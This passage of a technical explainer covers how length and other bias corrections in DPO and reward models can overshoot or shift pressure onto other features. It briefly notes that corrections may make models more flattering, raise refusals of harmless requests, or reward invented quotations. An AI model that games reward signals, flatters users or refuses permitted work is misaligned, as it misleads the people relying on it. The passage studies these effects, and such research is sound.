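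BA-DPO also removed only part of the bias it had an offset for. This may be partly because omitting one bias makes the other, which has an offset, look smaller. Suppose annotators have a bias of 1 in log-odds toward women's names and another of 1 toward Black-coded names, with names assigned at random. Between equally good responses, the one with the woman's name wins 88% of the time when race coding also favors it, 73% when race coding is the same for both, and 50% when race coding favors the other response. Overall, it wins 71% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.90. An offset that settles at 0.90 leaves 0.10 for the policy to learn, which a small β then magnifies.

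### Reward models that learned to dislike length

Corrections can also overshoot, and this seems to have happened in some of the best reward models. For each grade-school maths question, *One Bias After Another* used a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a verbose correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. Each reward model had to choose between the incorrect answer and one of the correct ones.

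An older reward model based on DeBERTa was no better than chance with the concise answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. The study doesn't show which curation step was responsible.

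The researchers' own remedy works inside a trained reward model. They average its internal activations over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from every activation vector h:

corrected h = h − (p·h)p.

The final layer that turns h into a reward is usually linear, in which case this subtracts a number from each response's reward. The correction then has the form of a feature offset with p·h as the feature, though developers apply it after training and keep using it. On the maths questions, it narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers in both directions without lowering accuracy.

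*Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested this probe alongside another correction, which fits one smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each corrected reward model selected the one it scored highest. The table shows the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, and how often the selected answer beat the uncorrected reward model's selection after adjusting for length.

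| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | With curve | With probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

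The curve turned all three Skywork models from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. The probe did better overall, but removing the reliance on length did not always go together with choosing better answers. The probe left the Allen AI model's scores with almost no correlation with length, yet its picks got worse. The smallest Skywork model's picks improved slightly with the curve, even though it swung furthest toward short answers.

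### Four outcomes

The paper sorts corrections by their effects on the quality of the model's answers and on other spurious features. Its main categories are success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect, with "contaminated success" as a mixed case.

| Quality of the answers | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
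| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The scheme needs only the model before the correction and the model after it, so it also applies to DPO offsets. But it has two odd conventions: any change in another spurious feature counts as a redirection, even if that bias shrinks, and a correction counts as a success only if quality improves. BA-DPO removed most of the bias toward certain names but hardly changed the judged quality, so it would count as "no effect" at best under this scheme, although someone who cares about fair treatment of names would reasonably call it a success.

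With those reservations, the results fall roughly as follows.

| Result | Another spurious feature | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, λ = 8 | stated confidence rose | TriviaQA accuracy fell | harmful substitution, perhaps mostly overcorrection |
| R-DPO on MultiPref, 0.5B, α = 0.02 | Markdown rose in one run | judge's score fell | harmful substitution on top of overcorrection |
| R-DPO on MultiPref, 0.5B, α = 0.005 | no clear change in Markdown | no clear change | no effect, as far as measured |
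| R-DPO on Reddit summaries, β = 0.05 | not measured | win rate fell | overcorrection or harmful substitution |
| Probe, four of five reward models | not measured | win rate rose | success or contaminated success |

The Reddit result comes from Park and colleagues' original tests. At β = 0.05, adding the length penalty lowered the win rate from about 0.56 to 0.45 or 0.44, depending on the penalty's strength. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, while *Reward Bias Substitution* estimates that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, and part of the drop may reflect the GPT-4 judge's bias toward longer answers.

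When a correction makes answers worse, trying weaker versions helps to find out why. If a weaker version does better than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality. On MultiPref, reducing α from 0.02 to 0.005 brought the judge's score back to about DPO's level, so most of the damage came from the strength of the penalty. But the weaker penalty didn't clearly beat plain DPO.

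Most published work can't be classified this precisely. Of the 30 papers surveyed on correcting biases in preference training, five reported worse answers in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers but didn't track enough other features to rule out a shift to another feature. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the model's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained model's stated confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

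### Correcting several features at once

A natural response is to declare more features and give each its own offset. BA-DPO's results on names support this, since declaring both attributes removed most of both biases. This approach would also address the Markdown problem if Markdown were declared. But each added feature leaves fewer pairs without an offset, and those pairs give the cleanest evidence about quality. Features such as length and confidence also carry some information about quality, and correcting several together may remove more of that information than correcting one.

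The larger limit is that the pressure could move to a feature that is not on the list. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends claiming only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. A developer could easily miss, for example, whether a response endorses the user's behavior. The paper analyzed 14,375 responses to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and post. A correction for length could therefore make a model more flattering, though the GRPO experiment found no significant change in how often models gave in to pushback. Declaring this feature would require a model to judge whether each response endorses the user, and that model would have its own biases.

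Reward models favor some features that no one would think of in advance. The paper cites an automated audit of the Skywork reward model used in the GRPO experiment. The audit tested 17 candidate features while holding length fixed. The reward model favored 10 that a stronger language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from a named official.

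## Which measurements can show a real improvement?

A model that hasn't improved can still do well on the three checks developers normally run after adding a length offset: whether the answers got shorter, whether the reward still correlates with length, and whether the new model wins more comparisons.

Length alone is a poor measure of improvement. The shortest answers on MultiPref came from R-DPO with a length penalty so strong that the judge rated them below the reference policy's answers.

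A zero correlation between reward and length can be the wrong target. In the earlier two-feature example, quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, so a reward that measured quality perfectly would also have a correlation of 0.5 with length. Bringing that correlation to zero means subtracting half the length from the quality (both in standard deviations). The corrected reward would give the shorter of two equally good answers a higher score.

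Win rates depend on what the judge prefers. At 8 billion parameters, the judge in Ferrara and colleagues' study ranked the methods by answer length, so its ratings at that size are weak evidence about whether a correction made the answers worse.

### Benchmarks that correct for length

One remedy is to adjust the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this with a logistic regression that predicts the AI judge's choices between a model and a fixed baseline:

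P(the judge picks the model's answer) = σ(a + g × tanh(Δ/s) + d(x)).

Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d(x) adjusts for the instruction x, and Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. The standard deviation of these length differences is s, and g measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The benchmark computes the win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging σ(a + d(x)) over all instructions.

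The length term is a feature offset. Like BA-DPO's offset, it is used only to fit the votes, which here come from the judge, and is then removed.

Suppose g is 1 and a model's answers are typically one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is then about −0.76, and a raw win rate of 32% becomes a length-controlled rate of about 50%. This correction is fair if the judge's preference for length is pure bias. If half of that preference reflects useful material that the short answers left out, the fair figure is about 41%, and the correction hides a real loss. R-DPO can make the same mistake in training by treating useful material as length bias. A developer can therefore train and score a model under the same assumption, in which case a good score doesn't show whether the assumption is right.

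Votes alone can't distinguish a shared bias from quality. This regression can still return a single value of g because it assumes that, after controlling for the instruction, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, offers a similar adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described it in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). It adds differences in length and Markdown to the Bradley-Terry model behind the rankings:

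P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + weights × style differences).

The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Style control uses the same weights for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate g for each. Style control also adjusts for Markdown as well as length, so a model gains less by swapping length for formatting. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, controlling for length substantially reorders the Arena's rankings.

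Some evidence suggests that the AlpacaEval adjustment helps. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than the Arena's voters did. But the voters favor longer answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't mean the bias is gone.

The adjustment also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a result from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) in which the same model got length-controlled win rates between 23% and 29%, depending only on the answer length requested in the instructions. Some of this six-point range may reflect real differences in quality, since a tight limit can force a model to leave out something useful. Still, a change in length alone could produce gains as large as those from masking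 common words (about three points) or from HyPO with Mistral 7B (about four).

When the user sets a length limit, an answer's length can be right or wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested models based on Llama 2 70B with progressively tighter limits. DPO broke fewer than half of the mildest limits and nearly all of the tightest. R-DPO broke about as many, while a version of DPO trained on length instructions broke fewer than 10% at every level. R-DPO made answers shorter without making the model much better at writing to a given length. Its length-controlled win rate was no higher than DPO's, and sometimes lower.

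### Why a fixed test set is not enough

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the score uses the reward before and after the correction, every measured feature, and the true quality of each response.

The proof constructs a counterexample. Give each response a length, a level of confidence and a quality, and let the learned reward be their sum. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are independent of each other. Now optimize against these same rewards from four reference policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. As in the earlier example, removing the reward for length changes the average of another feature in proportion to minus its correlation with length. With β = 1:

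| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

Every row has the same test set and rewards, so any score computed from them is also the same. The outcome depends on which responses the reference policy tends to write, so knowing the true quality of the test responses doesn't help.

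The third row counts as substitution even though confidence falls. With a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the proof would still hold.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test set, had a rank correlation with the quality of the result of 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several samples, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore only partly predicts how good the result will be.

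If the test responses come from the reference policy and β is known, weighting each response by e^(reward/β) gives an estimate of what the optimized policy would write. This works for small changes. If optimization moves a normally distributed feature by two standard deviations, 10,000 weighted samples give about as precise an estimate as 180 samples drawn directly from the optimized policy. At three standard deviations, they are about as informative as one direct sample.

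Scores based only on rankings also ignore the scale of the reward. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but keeps the best policy closer to the reference policy, just as doubling β would. A correction that happens to shrink the reward can therefore seem to reduce every bias at once.

For DPO, the paper proves the impossibility result only for corrections applied directly to a trained model's implicit reward. The researchers expect the result to hold for R-DPO and BA-DPO, which change the loss and retrain, but don't prove it. Their expectation seems reasonable. For example, SamPO improved the held-out gap, which is a score on fixed pairs, while producing longer answers at 0.5B.

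### What the models' own answers add

A second theorem shows that the policy-induced distributions, the responses the models produce before and after the correction, supply the missing information. The outcomes in the table depend only on the changes in average quality and in the averages of the other spurious features, and one can calculate these changes from samples of both models' responses and look up the outcome. This works for any two models, however they were trained, so it covers R-DPO and BA-DPO.

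The theorem assumes that someone knows the true quality of each answer and has a complete list of spurious features. It also covers only averages, so a model that becomes overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones might show no change.

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena do use the models' own answers, but they estimate only quality, not changes in other features. The win rate alone therefore can't distinguish success from contaminated success when it rises, or overcorrection from harmful substitution when it falls.

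### Re-testing a length calibration

The smooth-curve correction from the previous section comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). *Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested it on AlpacaEval answers pooled across prompts and found that the size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five reward models. By that measure, the correction almost eliminated the length bias.

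Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation ended up negative for four of the five reward models.

For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, both with a reward of 1, and another has answers of 400 and 500 tokens, both with a reward of 4. Length makes no difference to the reward within either prompt, but across all four answers, the reward rises by 0.009 per token. Subtracting 0.009 per token from each answer's reward brings the pooled correlation between length and reward to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.9 less than the shorter one.

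Optimization compares answers to the same prompt, so the new penalty affects it but the difference between prompts does not. *One Bias After Another* makes the same criticism of length corrections in general. A DPO offset avoids this error because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A pooled test of a DPO model could still mislead, because the model's implicit reward leaves out β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt.

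On grade-school maths problems, the calibration pushed in the other direction. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each of 807 problems:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
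| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 66.2% |

The four newer reward models had almost no length bias on these problems before calibration, but calibration introduced one. Accuracy mostly held up, with one clear exception.

These results don't mean the calibration is useless, because the researchers used one fixed strength for all the reward models, and picking the best of 64 answers only roughly approximates training. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, training Llama 3 8B models with DPO on calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points over DPO on uncalibrated rewards. But that result combines a length-corrected reward with a length-corrected benchmark, and the re-test used the same benchmark for its AlpacaEval comparisons.

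### Thirty papers without enough evidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 papers, and none gave enough evidence to establish a success. Five, including R-DPO, had worse answers in some setting. Thirteen, including SimPO, SamPO and LMPO, didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality.

The standard is demanding because a paper has to measure both quality and a stated list of other features on the model's own answers. Few of the papers came close to meeting it, though falling short doesn't mean that a method failed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported one of the fullest sets of measurements among the twelve papers with better answers. Besides length, they tracked how often the model refused harmless requests, and found that refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common after their correction. BA-DPO, which isn't in the survey, also comes closer than most because Ferrara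 and colleagues checked the generated answers for Markdown.

ODIN, introduced by Chen, Zhu and colleagues in 2024, gives a reward model a separate output for length. Three studies compared its policies with ordinary ones in different ways and got different results. In the original tests, ODIN's policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues compared policies after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary ones 261. ODIN won 28% of the comparisons and lost 31%. In a third study, ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12.19%, against 18.97% for the ordinary policy. That ODIN policy scored below the model it was trained from, so the training may have failed. The studies also used different data and models, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

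### A test for a length or rarity offset

The theorems and the failures above suggest a fairly concrete protocol. It requires more work than a single benchmark run, mostly to train and sample a few extra models.

1. Before training, write down the target for the corrected feature, the other features to track and the measure of quality. Any feature added after seeing the results is a lead for the next experiment.
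2. Train plain DPO and the offset at several strengths (to detect overcorrection), with at least three random seeds and two reference policies from different model families.
3. Plant some extra bias. For length, take a random fifth of the votes that the shorter response won and give them to the longer one. Then train with the offset on both the original and the altered votes.
4. Sample answers to new prompts from every model and compare them prompt by prompt. Report the KL divergence from the reference policy too, so that readers can spot a model that has merely learned less.
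5. Compare the corrected model with a cheap alternative that matches it on the corrected feature, such as a DPO model with an instruction to be brief.
6. Measure the other features on the same answers.
7. Measure quality with tasks that have checkable answers, and with blind comparisons by people. Report win rates both with and without length control.

The planted bias in step 3 allows a test that needs no judgment of quality. On MultiPref pairs with a clear difference in length, the bias would raise the longer response's share of the votes from 73% to 78%. At β = 0.1, a DPO model that fully fitted this change would multiply the odds of the longer response by about 19. A learned offset should absorb the change, so the two corrected models should write answers of about the same length. With R-DPO, the developer would have to raise α by hand. The test can't show whether the offset also removed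 the right amount of the original bias.

The details differ between length and rarity:

| | Length offset | Rarity offset |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected feature | tokens per answer | mean surprisal per token, under the reference policy and under an outside model |
| Other features | Markdown, stated confidence, hedging, endorsement of the user | length, overused words, Markdown, stated confidence |
| Checks on quality | factual and maths questions, requests with a length limit | factual and maths questions, readers' ratings of clarity |
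| Cheap alternative | DPO model told to be brief | DPO model sampled at a temperature that gives the same mean surprisal |

A rarity offset needs the outside model because text can become more predictable to one family of models but not to another, as Nik Khah and Bahreini found with short stories.

With 800 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, as large as many reported gains. Reducing the margin to one point takes almost 10,000 prompts. More prompts don't reduce the differences between training runs, so the extra seeds are still necessary.

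### The judge may be wrong

Step 7 is the weak point of the protocol because the second theorem assumes that true quality is known, but in practice a person or a model has to estimate it.

Suppose a correction improves the answers by 0.2 on the preference-logit scale and also makes them shorter. If the judge's bias against the shorter answers is 0.3, its logit for the corrected model is −0.1, and the corrected model wins only 47.5% of the time even though its answers are better. The win rate measures only the sum of the improvement and the judge's bias, so it can't separate the two, and the training votes have the same ambiguity.

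Expert ratings can be of limited help in measuring improvement because experts disagree. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Jafari Meimandi, Rust and colleagues (2026) in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same responses about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging over more psychiatrists would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

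Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem but cover only part of what people want from a model. Whether a model appears to improve can depend on which task is used. In the length-penalty experiment, multiple-choice accuracy held steady while accuracy on trivia questions fell.

An imperfect judge can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to length and to any feature that training might have favored instead once length was corrected. Assertiveness is a particular concern because Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. If a length correction makes a model more assertive, human ratings could rise as accuracy falls. Testing a judge for such errors would require pairs of responses reliably known to be equal in quality, which are as hard to obtain for testing as for training.
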